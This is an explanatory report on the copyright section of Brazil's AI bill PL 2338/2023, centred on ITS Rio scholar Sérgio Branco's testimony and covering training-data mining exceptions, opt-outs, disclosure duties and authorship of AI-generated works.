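# ITS Rio on copyright, AI training and payment to creators in Brazil's AI bill

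## Who are ITS Rio and Sérgio Branco, and what does Brazilian copyright law say about AI training today?

Brazil's Congress is considering a general law on artificial intelligence, Bill (Projeto de Lei, or PL) 2338/2023. The Senate passed it in December 2024 with a section on copyright, Articles 62 to 66, that would require AI developers to pay for the protected works they use in training. The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), a non-profit research organisation, takes part in the debate over that section mainly through its co-founder Sérgio Branco, a scholar of copyright and the public domain. Branco accepts that generative AI can harm creators and that developers should pay in some cases. But he thinks the bill's payment duty is too broad, and that it could drive training out of Brazil while bringing little money to creators.

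### The institute and its copyright scholar

ITS Rio studies the effects of technology in Brazil and abroad. Its *Privacy Policy* (2019) lists research, courses and teaching materials among its activities. According to Columbia Global Centers' *ITS*, the institute follows the model of an independent think tank, and its founders already had more than ten years of experience in the field. Its directors include Carlos Affonso Souza and Fabro Steibel. The World Economic Forum's *Carlos Affonso Souza* also lists Souza as a law professor at the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ), and the forum's *Fabro Steibel* lists Steibel as the institute's executive director.

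The institute also advocates particular policies. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition concerned with free expression and privacy, announced the institute's membership in *ITS Rio joins GNI*, which lists access to knowledge among its causes, the one closest to copyright. Recent reports on the institute's site include a design for a Brazilian institute on AI safety and opportunities. Its entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, a third-party directory, is titled *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro (ITS)* and lists two grants from the philanthropic organisation Luminate, $575,000 in 2017 and $900,000 in 2019, and no later funder.

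Branco holds a master's degree and a doctorate in civil law from UERJ and teaches at Ibmec, a private university. He was also a research fellow and professor at Sciences Po in Paris from 2023 to 2025. He works as a lawyer and consultant too, according to *Direitos Autorais e Inteligência Artificial Generativa* (2025), the slides for his testimony to the Chamber of Deputies, Brazil's lower house. His scholarship covers the parts of copyright that let the public use works freely: the public domain (works whose economic rights have expired), on which he has written a book; open licences, by which an author grants everyone certain uses in advance; and limitations, the rules that allow some uses of a protected work without permission or payment. One of the slides describes copyright as a 19th-century system that took its settled form by restricting access. On AI training, he proposed to the deputies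 a combination of freedom to mine works in some cases, payment in the rest, and protection for authors.

Branco has set out his position at two hearings. He spoke to the deputies on 10 September 2025 and to the Social Communication Council, which advises Congress on media matters, on 3 August 2026. The council session is recorded in Senado Federal's *12ª Reunião de 2026 do Conselho de Comunicação Social* (2026). He appeared both times as a director of ITS Rio, but the opinions were his own. He presented them as his reading of the bill, with phrases such as "in my view", and the institute's only part in the testimony was its name on his slides and in his introduction.

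### Rights, authors and rights holders

Brazil's copyright law, Law 9.610 of 1998, gives authors two sets of rights. Moral rights let an author insist on a credit and object to changes that damage the work's integrity. The author cannot sell or waive these rights. Economic rights cover uses of the work, such as copying, publishing or adapting it, or storing it in a database, and the author can transfer them to someone else.

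Under Article 29, the basic rule on economic rights, any kind of use of a work requires the author's prior and express permission. The first use it lists is reproduction, in whole or in part. On its face, the rule covers even a copy that no human ever reads.

Because economic rights can be transferred, the author and the rights holder (*titular*) are often different people. The author is the natural person who created the work, and the rights holder is whoever owns the economic rights, in many cases a publisher, record label or film producer. An illustrator who has sold all the economic rights in her drawings to a publisher is still their author, but the publisher licenses the drawings and collects the fees. Branco devoted a slide to this distinction in his presentation to the deputies because the Senate's text provides for payment to rights holders.

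Contracts signed before generative AI raise another difficulty, because the parties could hardly have had AI training in mind. Branco told the council, while discussing a possible change to the bill, that the right to authorise training could count as a new right, and that the law's rules on contracts support leaving a new right with the author. Currently, he said, authors have already transferred their rights, and companies and intermediaries negotiate over the collections and receive the money.

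The law also contains a list of limitations, including quotation for study or criticism and the copying of short passages for private use. Lawyers often call the list closed because Brazil has no general standard like the American doctrine of fair use, which lets a court excuse a use that the statute does not name. Luca Schirru, a specialist in regulation at the Brazilian Institute of Information in Science and Technology (Ibict), told the council that a comparison of research limitations in copyright laws around the world placed Brazil among the most prohibitive countries. A company training a commercial model would have even less room under these limitations than a university doing research.

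### Why training involves copying

The developer of a language model first gathers a very large body of text, usually with programs that visit web pages and save copies of them. The developer then removes menus, advertising and duplicates, which produces cleaned copies, and stores the result in a dataset. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a number. The model then repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each round the training software adjusts the model's internal values, called weights, to reduce the error. The finished model consists of these weights rather than stored files, although models sometimes reproduce passages of their training material. Image and music models learn by other procedures, but they also start from a stored collection of works.

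Most of the copying therefore takes place before the model has learned anything, and Schirru saw the copyright problem at this stage. He said only that building the database and making clean copies may count as uses reserved to the rights holder. He also asked the council not to equate training with text and data mining (TDM), the automated copying and analysis of large collections to find patterns. Mining is one step in training a model, but researchers and journalists also use it for work that doesn't involve generative AI.

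### What Branco and the Culture Ministry agree on

The government wants compulsory payment for training, and its main voice on the subject is Marcos Alves de Souza, secretary for copyright and intellectual rights at the Ministry of Culture. Branco disagrees with Souza about the bill, but he told the council he agreed entirely with him that, under present law, neither Article 29 nor the chapter on limitations allows anyone to train AI on protected works without permission.

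Souza went further and counted. Until Congress passes the bill, he said, unlicensed use of protected content in training and in generating answers breaks at least seven provisions of the copyright law, for each work and each use:

1. Mining reproduces the work.
2. Tokenising reproduces it again.
3. The developer includes the work in a database.
4. The developer breaks technical protection measures, such as paywalls.
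5. The developer breaks the rights-management information attached to the work.
6. The developer derives something new from the work.
7. The process separates authors from their works and may damage the works' integrity, against their moral rights.

Plagiarism in the output could come on top.

The items differ in strength. The first two are different acts covered by the same right, reproduction. The fourth depends on how a developer obtained the material. Souza reasoned that mining had swept up everything on the internet and so must have broken digital locks. Branco confines his argument to works that anyone can reach lawfully, without getting round a paywall, and the fourth item does not apply to those. It is arguable whether a model's weights derive, in the legal sense, from any particular book or song, and Souza himself said only that tokenising can harm integrity "in some measure". The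 reproduction claim is solid, and a single unlicensed copy that no limitation covers is enough for an infringement, so the conclusion the two men share does not need all seven items.

Brazilian courts have hardly tested how the copyright law applies to AI training. Carla Egydio, who represents journalism organisations on the council, said that the country has too few decisions to show how the law applies across different kinds of work. She preferred that Congress settle the matter rather than judges. Souza said there are few cases because going to court is difficult in Brazil and many rights holders are waiting for the bill.

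The best-known lawsuit, brought by the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* against OpenAI, ended in a settlement without a ruling. Souza called this a kind of confession, arguing that a company sure of its position would not have settled. That is weak evidence, since companies also settle to avoid costs and the risk of an unfavourable precedent. Another newspaper, *O Estado de S. Paulo*, has licensed its content to OpenAI. When training happens abroad, a Brazilian author may have to rely on foreign law, and much of Branco's criticism of Article 65 stems from this problem.

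### The bill's path through Congress

On 17 February 2022 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, set up a commission of jurists to draft a text on AI. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it. After the commission reported, Pacheco introduced the bill, PL 2338, in May 2023. A temporary Senate committee took it up with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's report and proposes changes to the text.

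Senators offered nearly 200 amendments, and copyright remained in dispute to the end. At the committee's last session on the bill, on 5 December 2024, Gomes accepted one copyright amendment in full and seven in part, and rejected four. In Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he explains that he wanted to balance the sectors involved without unduly restricting copyright and related rights (the rights of performers, producers and broadcasters). He also thanked the artists who had campaigned in public. The full Senate passed the bill the following week.

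The bill went to a special committee of the Chamber of Deputies on 29 April 2025, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025), in *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, counted 12 hearings up to 30 September, the first only to settle the work plan. In the other 11, 33.1% of the speakers came from the private sector, 27.7% from government, 21.6% from civil society and 15% from the technical and scientific community. The committee devoted its 2 September session, eight days before Branco appeared, to generative AI and copyright. Rodrigues and colleagues found that some questions were still open, including whether developers should pay for training as such or for commercial use. Regional seminars began on 10 October.

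The government then sent Congress a second bill, to create a national system for governing AI (SIA), because in Brazil only the executive can propose laws on the organisation of the federal administration. In December 2025, Marques Junior (2025) submitted this bill to the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers in *Indicação no 121 2025* and asked for a legal opinion. Souza told the council that, under the plan, the data protection authority (ANPD) would coordinate the system and the Ministry of Culture would regulate copyright.

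The main bill has moved slowly since. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* reported that Ribeiro was still writing his report and that Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first. Such an understanding matters because a bill that the Chamber amends goes back to the senators. On 3 August the council was still waiting for Ribeiro's report. By 1 October 37 other proposals were being considered with the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). On 19 November, when the Chamber had still not voted, Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026) listed AI regulation among the government's priorities for the end of the year.

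The text before the deputies is therefore still the one the Senate passed, and its copyright section has five articles:

- Article 62 makes developers publish a summary of the protected content they used.
- Article 63 allows some mining of protected works without permission or payment.
- Article 64 lets rights holders forbid the use of their works in AI development outside the cases in Article 63.
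- Article 65 makes those who use protected works for mining, training or developing AI systems pay the rights holders.
- Article 66 requires respect for personality rights when AI systems use a real person's image or voice.

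## Who is the author of a work made with AI, and when does the output infringe?

None of the five articles in the bill's copyright section settles who owns what an AI system produces. For now, that question falls under Law 9.610, which Congress wrote in 1998 without generative AI in mind. Infringement is a separate question from ownership, since a picture can have no author and still copy someone else's.

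### Why the author must be a person

Schirru (2019), in *Inteligência artificial e o direito autoral*, finds three conditions for authorship in Article 11 of the law: the author must be a natural person, perform an act of creation, and produce a literary, artistic or scientific work. Neither software nor a company meets the first condition. The article adds that companies may receive the protection given to authors in certain cases, but Schirru reads this as ownership of rights, not authorship. An earlier law, from 1973, treated a company that organised a collective work as its author, but Congress did not keep that rule.

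Other provisions also suggest that an author must be human. Heirs inherit the author's economic rights, which generally last for 70 years after the author's death. That term can't be calculated for a program, because a program doesn't die.

The user who typed the prompt is a natural person, though, so whether they are the author depends on the act of creation. Schirru takes up a test proposed in 1997 by José de Oliveira Ascensão, a Portuguese copyright scholar. Under this test, a user who can foresee the result and steers the machine towards it is the author. If the user only sets some parameters and cannot predict the content, copyright does not cover the result, because no human created it.

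Schirru compares two projects. The makers of the short film *Sunspring* trained an AI system on dozens of science-fiction screenplays and had it write a new one. They expected science fiction, but could not have known the plot, characters or dialogue in advance. The team behind The Next Rembrandt wanted a new painting in Rembrandt's style and specified a white man in his thirties with facial hair, facing right and wearing a black costume, a white collar and a hat, so the software was closer to a tool. On Ascensão's test, the painting has a much stronger claim to human authorship than the screenplay, and a chatbot's answer to a short prompt is more like the screenplay.

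### If nobody is the author

The law does not quite put output without an author in the public domain, though anyone seems free to use it. A text that no human created fits none of the three groups of works the law places there: those whose copyright term has expired, those whose authors died without heirs, and those by unknown authors, apart from ethnic and traditional knowledge.

Branco's 2011 book on the public domain, which Schirru quotes, avoids this problem by counting works that never had legal protection as part of the public domain. The legal scholar Stéphanie Choisy prefers to call these a "common fund", because works in the public domain proper keep some moral rights and works that never had protection have none. Branco accepted the difference but found that the law treats the two groups practically the same. On this view, anyone could copy, adapt or sell a picture that a machine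 made without human creativity, and the person who ordered it could not object.

Schirru applied Branco's category to AI output in a paper for an ITS Rio research group on AI and inclusion. He also borrowed two of Branco's arguments. The first is that a larger public domain gives creators more material to build on. The second is about incentives. Branco had asked what creation anyone can expect from a dead author if exclusive rights exist to encourage creation, and Schirru asked the same about a machine.

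Branco's theory therefore fits the view that nobody owns such output, but he has written little on the question and did not say who owns it in either of his testimonies. ITS Rio has not published much on it either. In 2017, Carlos Affonso Souza, one of its directors, doubted whether legal personality for robots, which the European Parliament was then considering, was the right answer. He was discussing compensation for victims of damage, which has little to do with authorship.

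### The user, the developer and the owners of the training data

The user has the best claim to authorship of the output. Nascimento, in *Autoria e direitos autorais de obras criadas por inteligência artificial generativa*, treats a chatbot as an instrument, like a painter's brush, and finds authorship in the user's intentions, choices and editing. The essay recalls a 19th-century dispute over photography, in which critics such as Baudelaire thought that photographers only pressed a button. The jurist Eugène Pouillet replied that they chose the framing, light, distance and perspective, and his view prevailed. But a photographer's choices largely determine what appears in the picture, while a prompt leaves most of that to the system.

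Under Article 11, a company cannot be an author, even if it developed and paid for the AI system and the output could not exist without that work. The individual programmers did not conceive the particular novel or picture, and they already have copyright in the software under a separate law. Schirru adds that protecting an investment is not, in theory, the purpose of copyright.

Developers may not want to be treated as authors. Marcos da Cunha e Souza (2023), in *Inteligência artificial e serviços*, argues that companies such as OpenAI and Midjourney earn money from the service, not from copyright in what it generates. As Nascimento notes, the terms of use often assign rights in the output to the user. Such a clause does not settle authorship, because if nobody owns the output, the company has no rights to transfer.

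Foreign scholars have proposed changing the law instead. Lopes (2023) describes a 2012 proposal by Annemarie Bridy to treat an AI system like an employee, so that whoever fills the employer's role would count as the author, as American law already allows for some human work. Colin Davies argued in 2011 that AI output can differ greatly from anything its programmer planned, but that leaving it in the public domain would harm social welfare. He proposed giving the system itself legal personality. Davies would need evidence that people would produce less without exclusive rights, which is hard to assume when a new picture costs almost nothing to generate.

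The owners of the training data can argue that the model could produce nothing without it. But they made no choices about the particular output, and nobody could sensibly divide the rights in one chatbot answer among the writers of millions of texts. They have a better claim to payment for the training, and to a remedy if the output copies one of their works.

That leaves nobody as the owner, which fits the law well when the human did very little but badly when the human did a lot. In his doctoral thesis, *Direito autoral e inteligência artificial*, Schirru (2020) examined different models of ownership and found each at least partly inadequate on its own, because human input, the system's autonomy and the predictability of the result combine in so many ways. He proposed a special regime within copyright and related rights. Branco sat on the examining board, but the conclusion is Schirru's.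 Alessandro Vitor de Souza, in a dissertation at the University of Brasília, also preferred a special system, and did not consider machines' new ability to produce similar things a reason to revise the concept of the author.

The question is still open. Copyright scholar Allan Rocha de Souza (2026), who supervised Schirru's thesis, argues in his October article *Criação, inteligência artificial e direitos autorais* that using AI in creative work casts doubt on the traditional concepts of authorship and protected work.

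### From correcting a text to ordering one

At the council's August 2026 session, a member of the public asked what would decide whether someone is the author of a work. Marcos Alves de Souza of the Culture Ministry replied with two cases he called extreme, which appear in Senado Federal's transcript.

Souza said a person who writes an article and gives it to ChatGPT for revision or correction remains its author, because she created it. When a person only types a prompt asking for an article on some subject, the result is not a work, and copyright will not protect it.

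Both answers follow from current law. The writer had already put her thoughts into words, and ChatGPT did what a copy editor does. The person who wrote the prompt supplied only an idea, the subject, and the system chose all the words.

Many people work in between. Suppose a novelist spends two months writing a book with a chatbot. She supplies the plot, asks for a chapter, throws away five versions, keeps paragraphs from two others, rewrites the dialogue and rearranges the scenes. She has done far more than commission a novel, but the chatbot wrote many of the sentences that remain.

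Nascimento would probably call the user the author, and would look at how specific her prompts were. The prompt "Write a novel about love" produces something generic. A prompt for a dystopia in which AI controls human emotions, with a hero who resists and a happy ending, shows much more of the user's intention. But the longer prompt is still a premise, which another novelist could use without infringing. Detail helps the user's claim only if it extends to the wording, or develops the characters and events beyond mere ideas.

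In a comparable case, the US Copyright Office upheld protection for the text and layout of the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, which the human author had made, but refused it for the images, which the generator Midjourney had produced. The Office found that the user could not predict or control the images closely enough. Nascimento quotes a comment in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology Digest* that likens the user to a client who commissions an artist and leaves the execution to him. This reasoning is close to Ascensão's, though it does not bind Brazilian courts.

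Dividing up the work makes sense for a comic because the pictures and captions are easy to tell apart. In the novel, the writer's words and the chatbot's may appear in the same sentence. A judge would need the writer's drafts and chat history to separate them, and the writer may not have kept either.

Article 14 of the copyright law suggests another approach. Someone who adapts a work in the public domain owns the adaptation, but cannot stop others from making their own. If raw chatbot text belongs to the public domain in Branco's broad sense, the novelist would own her reworked version and anyone could use the raw chapters. Since nobody else is likely to have those chapters, owning the reworked version could be worth almost as much to her as owning everything. A rival could still copy any passage she had not changed. Souza said regulation would deal with authorship of the output, so his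 ministry may draw the line between these cases.

### When the output copies a protected work

AI output may contain someone else's work, regardless of who owns the output. Branco recommended to the deputies that output should count as infringement if it substantially reproduces a protected work, even if the training was lawful.

Much of this is already law, because Article 29 makes no exception for copies made by a machine. Souza told the council that when *Folha* announced its lawsuit against OpenAI, his team asked ChatGPT about the case and received a complete copy of the newspaper's own article. He considered this a full reproduction and possibly plagiarism. A court could reach the same conclusion without any new rule.

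Branco's rule would block a likely defence. Under the bill, a developer could train lawfully by relying on the free mining in Article 63 or by paying under Article 65, and then argue that its right to train on a book extends to whatever the model produces from it. The rule also fits the rest of Branco's position, because greater freedom to mine is easier to accept if authors keep a clear claim against copies in the output.

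The rule could also help Brazilian authors when a model was trained abroad. Even if the training was legal where it took place, a copy that reaches a user in Brazil is arguably a use in Brazil, so the author would have a better chance of relying on Brazilian law.

The recommendation is one sentence on a slide. Branco did not define "substantially", and two lines may be a small part of a novel but most of a short poem. He also did not say who would be liable. A member of the public asked the council whether the maker of the tool or the person who typed the prompt is responsible for plagiarism by AI, but none of the speakers addressed the question. A user who asks for the full text of a well-known song knows she is asking for someone else's work. But if the tool gives her a paragraph of an unknown journalist's article without her asking for it, she does not know it is copied, and the developer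 is better placed to prevent it.

According to Souza, the government's proposal to the Chamber would make explicit that commercial use of output requires a licence. The trigger would be the purpose of the use, rather than the output's resemblance to a particular work, as under Branco's rule.

### Why style is a harder problem

AI output can resemble an artist's work without reproducing any part of it. Allan Rocha de Souza's slides *Inteligência Artificial e Direitos Autorais* (September 2025) set out the usual rule that copyright protects original human expression but not ideas, concepts, facts or methods. A style, such as a way of using colour or building sentences, is not protected. If it were, the first painter to work in a new style could stop others from using it for decades.

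Branco told the council that style had never been a concern of copyright until AI made it one. If he wanted to paint like an artist he admired, he said, he could pay for lessons and equipment, practise for years, and still never produce anything acceptable. With AI, a person without talent can get a picture for the wall, an illustration for a book or music for a company video. The result only has to be good enough that nobody hires an illustrator or musician. Branco raised style to explain this substitution, and did not ask for a right over style.

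Souza agreed that style falls outside copyright, but only "at the human level". He said AI copies styles on a scale that no person could match, even in a life of more than a hundred years. His example was the Japanese animation studio Studio Ghibli. In March 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT image feature that could redraw personal photographs in the studio's style. Vilela reported that ChatGPT then passed 150 million weekly users. Souza said the trend soon reached the Brazilian comic series *Turma da Mônica*.

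The studio and its artists might suffer from the number of pictures produced, but lawful pictures do not infringe their rights just because there are a million of them. To act on Souza's point, Congress would have to create a new right and decide what counts as a style, who owns it and how long the right lasts. It would also have to avoid restricting human illustrators who work in the same tradition.

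His two examples may also differ legally. A family photograph redrawn in Ghibli's soft colours borrows only the style, but a picture of Mônica copies an existing character, so Branco's rule on substantial reproduction could apply. In both cases, the developer may have copied the original films or comics to train the model, and whether that copying needs permission does not depend on what the user's picture looks like.

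## When could works be mined without permission, and what would developers have to disclose?

The Senate's text lets research and heritage institutions mine protected works for free, under strict conditions. Branco wants a broader rule that makes free mining of lawfully accessible works a main principle.

The Chamber may delete these articles. In July, Gandelman (2026) told the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers in *Indicação 76/2026* that deputies were discussing whether to delete all or part of the copyright section. She attached the text of the five articles.

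### Who may mine for free under Article 63

Article 63 covers the automated use of protected content in text and data mining. The beneficiaries are scientific, research and educational organisations, museums, public archives and libraries. They must meet five conditions:

- They obtained access to the works lawfully.
- They have no commercial purpose.
- They use only what the task requires, without harming the rights holders' economic interests or competing with the normal exploitation of the works.
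- They store copies securely, and only for as long as they need them for the activity or for checking its results.
- They do not display or distribute the works.

An institution loses the benefit if a for-profit supplier of AI systems controls it, or if the two have other corporate or shareholding ties. Otherwise a company could have an affiliated research institute collect data for it. Companies may mine works without permission only for AI systems that combat copyright infringement.

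Article 63 permits mining for *pesquisa e desenvolvimento de sistemas de IA*, which can mean either research of any kind plus the development of AI systems, or only research and development on AI systems. A few extra words would remove the ambiguity. On the narrower reading, the article would not cover a historian who mines old newspapers to trace the use of a word, although her work threatens nobody's income.

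The approved text does not mention journalism, although Brasil de Fato (2024) reported on the day of the Senate vote that the bill allowed the use of protected content for research, journalism and education. The news report may have relied on an earlier draft. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026), the transcript of the August hearing, records Schirru telling the Social Communication Council that earlier versions had named journalism and the latest one had dropped it. The full Senate did not put it back. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023) shows that senators approved the committee's text with one change of wording, in Article 44.

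Egydio told the council that journalism organisations had wanted the exception, partly for fact-checking. Marina Pita, a digital policy official in the president's office, replied that the bill could define an exception for journalism more clearly.

### What Branco's change would do for four kinds of user

In his slides for the deputies, Branco proposed replacing Article 63's ban on mining for commercial purposes with a rule that mining must not compete with the normal exploitation of the work. The article already contains that rule, so in practice his amendment would delete the ban and leave the list of beneficiaries unchanged. His broader principle of free mining would require lengthening or removing that list, but he did not propose wording for that.

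A university can already do most of its mining under the Senate's text. Schirru's institute, Ibict, is starting a project, Savits, that will use AI, including generative AI, to help evaluate public policies. The system has to train on academic articles, patents and policy documents, and it would probably qualify if the institute has lawful access to them. The ban on commercial purposes becomes a problem when a university sells the resulting software or works with a company. Under Branco's wording, eligibility would instead depend on whether the project takes business away from the works it mined.

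Schirru's example of a newsroom was Aos Fatos, a fact-checking project that scans social networks and public sources for phrases common in disinformation. The scan does not replace the posts, so it would easily meet Branco's condition, but newsrooms are not on the list of beneficiaries. Putting journalism back on the list would not be enough for a newspaper that sells subscriptions, which needs both changes because its purpose is arguably commercial.

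Under the new wording alone, a startup that trained a program on published photographs to recognise crop diseases would still have to pay because it is a company, even though the program does not compete with the photographers. Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed a version of Article 63 without the list of institutions, but the committee's rapporteur rejected it, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). If Congress removed both the list and the ban on commercial purposes, the startup could mine the photographs for free.

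For a large chatbot developer, the result under that broader version would depend on what "compete" means. A chatbot that repeats a newspaper's articles clearly competes with them. An image generator is a harder case, because an illustrator may lose commissions when clients generate their own pictures, even if her existing drawings sell as well as before. Branco told the council that lost commissions were a further problem and harder to regulate. His wording may not cover them, because "normal exploitation of the work" refers to works that already exist. Read literally, it could let a large developer mine for free in a case that particularly concerns him. Judges could read it more broadly and consider the whole market for illustrations, but the developer has to decide before training, when it doesn't yet know how people will use the model.

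Both the Senate's text and Branco's proposal also depend on lawful access, which Article 63 does not define. Branco asked Congress for an objective definition. He draws the line at paywalls and other technical protection, which settles the easy cases. It remains unclear whether a developer may copy a page whose terms of use forbid automated copying, or a pirated novel posted on an open site, where the copy is illegal but no technical barrier protects it.

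### Does free mining break Brazil's treaty obligations?

Brazil belongs to the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, and to TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Both contain the three-step test, under which a limitation on copyright must apply only in certain special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably harm the rights holder's legitimate interests.

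Dalton Morato (2025), speaking for the reprographic rights association ABDR in *Audiência Pública Projeto de Lei 2338/2023*, asked the deputies to delete Article 63 and keep the other four articles. Morato argued that free mining fails all three steps.

On the first step, he said the article lets many kinds of institution use works on a large scale for any AI training, and affects distribution and communication to the public as well as copying. The point about distribution and communication is weak, because Article 63 forbids beneficiaries to display or distribute the works. He is right about the scale, but the article names the beneficiaries and the purpose, so it can be a special case even if they copy many works.

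Morato also argued that the exception would destroy any chance of a licensing market for AI training in Brazil, and that no impact study had shown a need for it. Yet commercial developers, the most likely buyers of licences, would still have to pay under the Senate's text. The argument is stronger for academic publishers, because universities are their main customers. But a university with lawful access has usually paid for a subscription, so the publisher would keep that income and lose only an extra fee for mining.

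He also argued that rights holders would lose control of their works while the beneficiaries gained an unfair advantage, and that the article sets no criteria for its application. The conditions in Article 63 are such criteria, but his slides quote only the sentence that introduces them. He has found a real gap, though, because the rule on corporate ties does not cover an unrelated company that builds a product on a model a university trained without any commercial purpose and released to the public.

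The Culture Ministry wants to strengthen that rule, which it calls a clause against "data laundering". Its Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais (2025) also told the deputies, in *Direitos de autor e direitos conexos no PL 2338/2023*, that mining fails two of the three steps, but did not say which two or why. The ministry did not ask the deputies to delete Article 63, although an objection to mining in general would apply to that article too.

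The Brazilian Copyright Institute (IBDAutoral), an association of researchers, had taken the opposite view in a submission on an earlier AI bill. Its *Inteligência Artificial, Direitos Autorais e Mineração de Textos e Dados* (2022) argues that mining extracts information, which copyright doesn't protect, and does not reproduce the works in the final product, so it cannot compete with their normal exploitation. The argument fits a statistical study of newspapers better than a generative model, which produces the same kind of material it was trained on.

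The submission also describes special appeal 964.404, in which the Superior Court of Justice treated the limitations in the copyright law as examples and used the three-step test to identify other free uses. A judge could therefore allow some research mining even without Article 63. IBDAutoral still thought the law was too uncertain for anyone to plan a project around it.

Article 63 as it stands has a good chance of passing the test. The EU, Japan and Singapore have the same treaty obligations and allow more mining than the Brazilian bill would.

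A rule open to every company would be harder to defend. The Instituto Millenium, a free-market think tank, proposed one in *IA Generativa e Direitos Autorais* (2025). The paper would extend Article 63 to any organisation, provided there is no reproduction, and argues that a machine that mines data is learning, not copying. But mining begins with copies, so this condition would rule out mining itself unless it applies only to the output. A limitation for any organisation also looks less like the "special case" that the treaty's first step requires. Branco's rule against competition would help with the second step, because it repeats the treaty's own limit, but not with the first.

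### Does a permission requirement reduce research?

Schirru gave the council two kinds of evidence that strict copyright law holds back research. The first was his international comparison of copyright laws. IBDAutoral's submission includes a map from a 2022 study by Flynn, Schirru, Palmedo and Izquierdo, which sorts countries into four groups. The most open laws can allow several research uses of every type of work. Laws in the second group exclude or restrict some types of work, and those in the third allow only private use by an individual. Brazil is in the last group, where researchers may reproduce only quotations and short passages. Mining needs whole works, so these rules make it practically impossible.

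According to Schirru, many countries with open copyright laws also rank high in the Global Innovation Index and produce a lot of AI research. He warned the council that this does not prove direct causation. Rich countries with many computer scientists may both do more AI research and have more reason to reform their copyright laws.

Schirru also cited more directly relevant studies, which found that data mining makes up a smaller share of research in countries where academics must ask permission for it. He did not name the studies or give figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. He repeated that the relation is not strictly causal. Comparing the same country before and after a change in the law would be more convincing, particularly if the law stayed the same in similar countries.

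The evidence gives Congress a reason to protect mining by universities. It is much less relevant to whether a large company should train a commercial chatbot without paying for the works it uses. Schirru himself thinks such companies should pay when their products may replace human work.

### How rights holders could opt out

Article 64 lets a rights holder forbid the use of its content in AI development, except where Article 63 allows free mining. At present a developer needs permission first, so a rights holder who says nothing has not agreed. In a letter to senators published by Pro-Música Brasil (2024), creative and journalism organisations asked Congress to keep prior authorisation for mining. The Senate chose an opt-out combined with payment, under which it seems that if the rights holder says nothing, the developer may use the work but must pay for it.

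Branco links the opt-out to payment differently. His slides describe free mining as the starting point and list opt-outs and licences under payment for the remaining cases. Developers could then probably mine a work for free unless its rights holder opted out, and a rights holder who wanted payment would have to opt out and negotiate. Branco asked Congress to define the opt-out's role clearly, but his own summary also leaves it somewhat unclear.

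Article 64 does not specify how rights holders can opt out. In *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, Jesus proposed letting them do so easily, for each work and by automated means, but the approved text does not include this. The Millenium institute suggested a machine-readable mark. A mark on a newspaper's website works only if developers' programs check for it, and it may not protect copies that other people have posted elsewhere.

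The right belongs to the rights holder, so if an illustrator has sold her economic rights to a publisher, the publisher decides. A holder who bans the use of a work after training can still claim damages under the applicable law, but Article 64 does not require the developer to retrain the model without the work.

Publishers that opt out may also lose search traffic. Marcos Alves de Souza of the Culture Ministry told the council that some publishers in the EU had opted out of AI use and then disappeared from search rankings. In an inquiry by Cade, Brazil's competition authority, every news outlet that gave evidence said it could not opt out in practice. The government has proposed requiring companies to provide technical means of opting out and barring them from retaliating in search results. Without such a rule, a newspaper that depends on search traffic might never use Article 64.

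### How the EU and the United States treat training

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two rules on mining. Article 3 lets research and heritage institutions mine works they acquired lawfully, but only for research. Article 4 also covers companies and commercial purposes, and it allows temporary copies for mining unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. The Senate's Article 63 resembles the EU's Article 3, but the Brazilian bill has nothing like Article 4. Branco's combination of free mining and an opt-out would bring Brazil closer to Article 4.

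Support for the European rule may be weakening. In September 2025 the Culture Ministry told the deputies that the EU and Japan were reconsidering their mining rules and restricting them to non-generative AI.

In late July 2026, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a society that manages music rights, against the AI music company Suno. Souza called the ruling a significant victory but did not explain the court's reasons, so it is unclear from his account whether the problem was the training or the songs that Suno produced.

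American courts apply the fair use doctrine case by case. As The Rio Times (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, two judges in California found in June 2025 that AI companies' copying was fair use, although one of them said such copying would often be illegal. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the ruling does not decide whether training a chatbot is fair use.

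Branco had told the council in August that the United States was unlikely to reject fair use for mining lawfully accessible works, partly for geopolitical reasons. The ROSS ruling makes that prediction less likely to hold for products that compete with the works they mine. It also supports his choice of competition as the test, because ROSS used Westlaw's material to build a substitute for Westlaw.

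The US Copyright Office has influenced both sides in Brazil. The Culture Ministry cites the Office's view that fair use should not cover AI whose output can replace human creations, while the Millenium institute cites the Office's advice to encourage voluntary agreements.

### What developers would have to publish

Under Article 62, a developer that uses protected content would have to publish a summary of that content on an easily accessible website. This duty is subject to trade secret protection, and a later regulation would set the details. Development includes mining, training, retraining, testing, validation and application, so a developer may have to update the summary after the model is in use. Universities that mine for free would also have to publish a summary, because Article 62 makes no exception for them.

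Branco supports the duty, which he sees both as a right of rights holders and as a way to build public trust in AI systems. He told the council that a complete list of works is impossible because many works, such as photographs, have no title or share one with other works. He acknowledged that the bill requires only summaries. He proposes that developers identify their databases in a standard, machine-readable format so that software could compare different companies' summaries.

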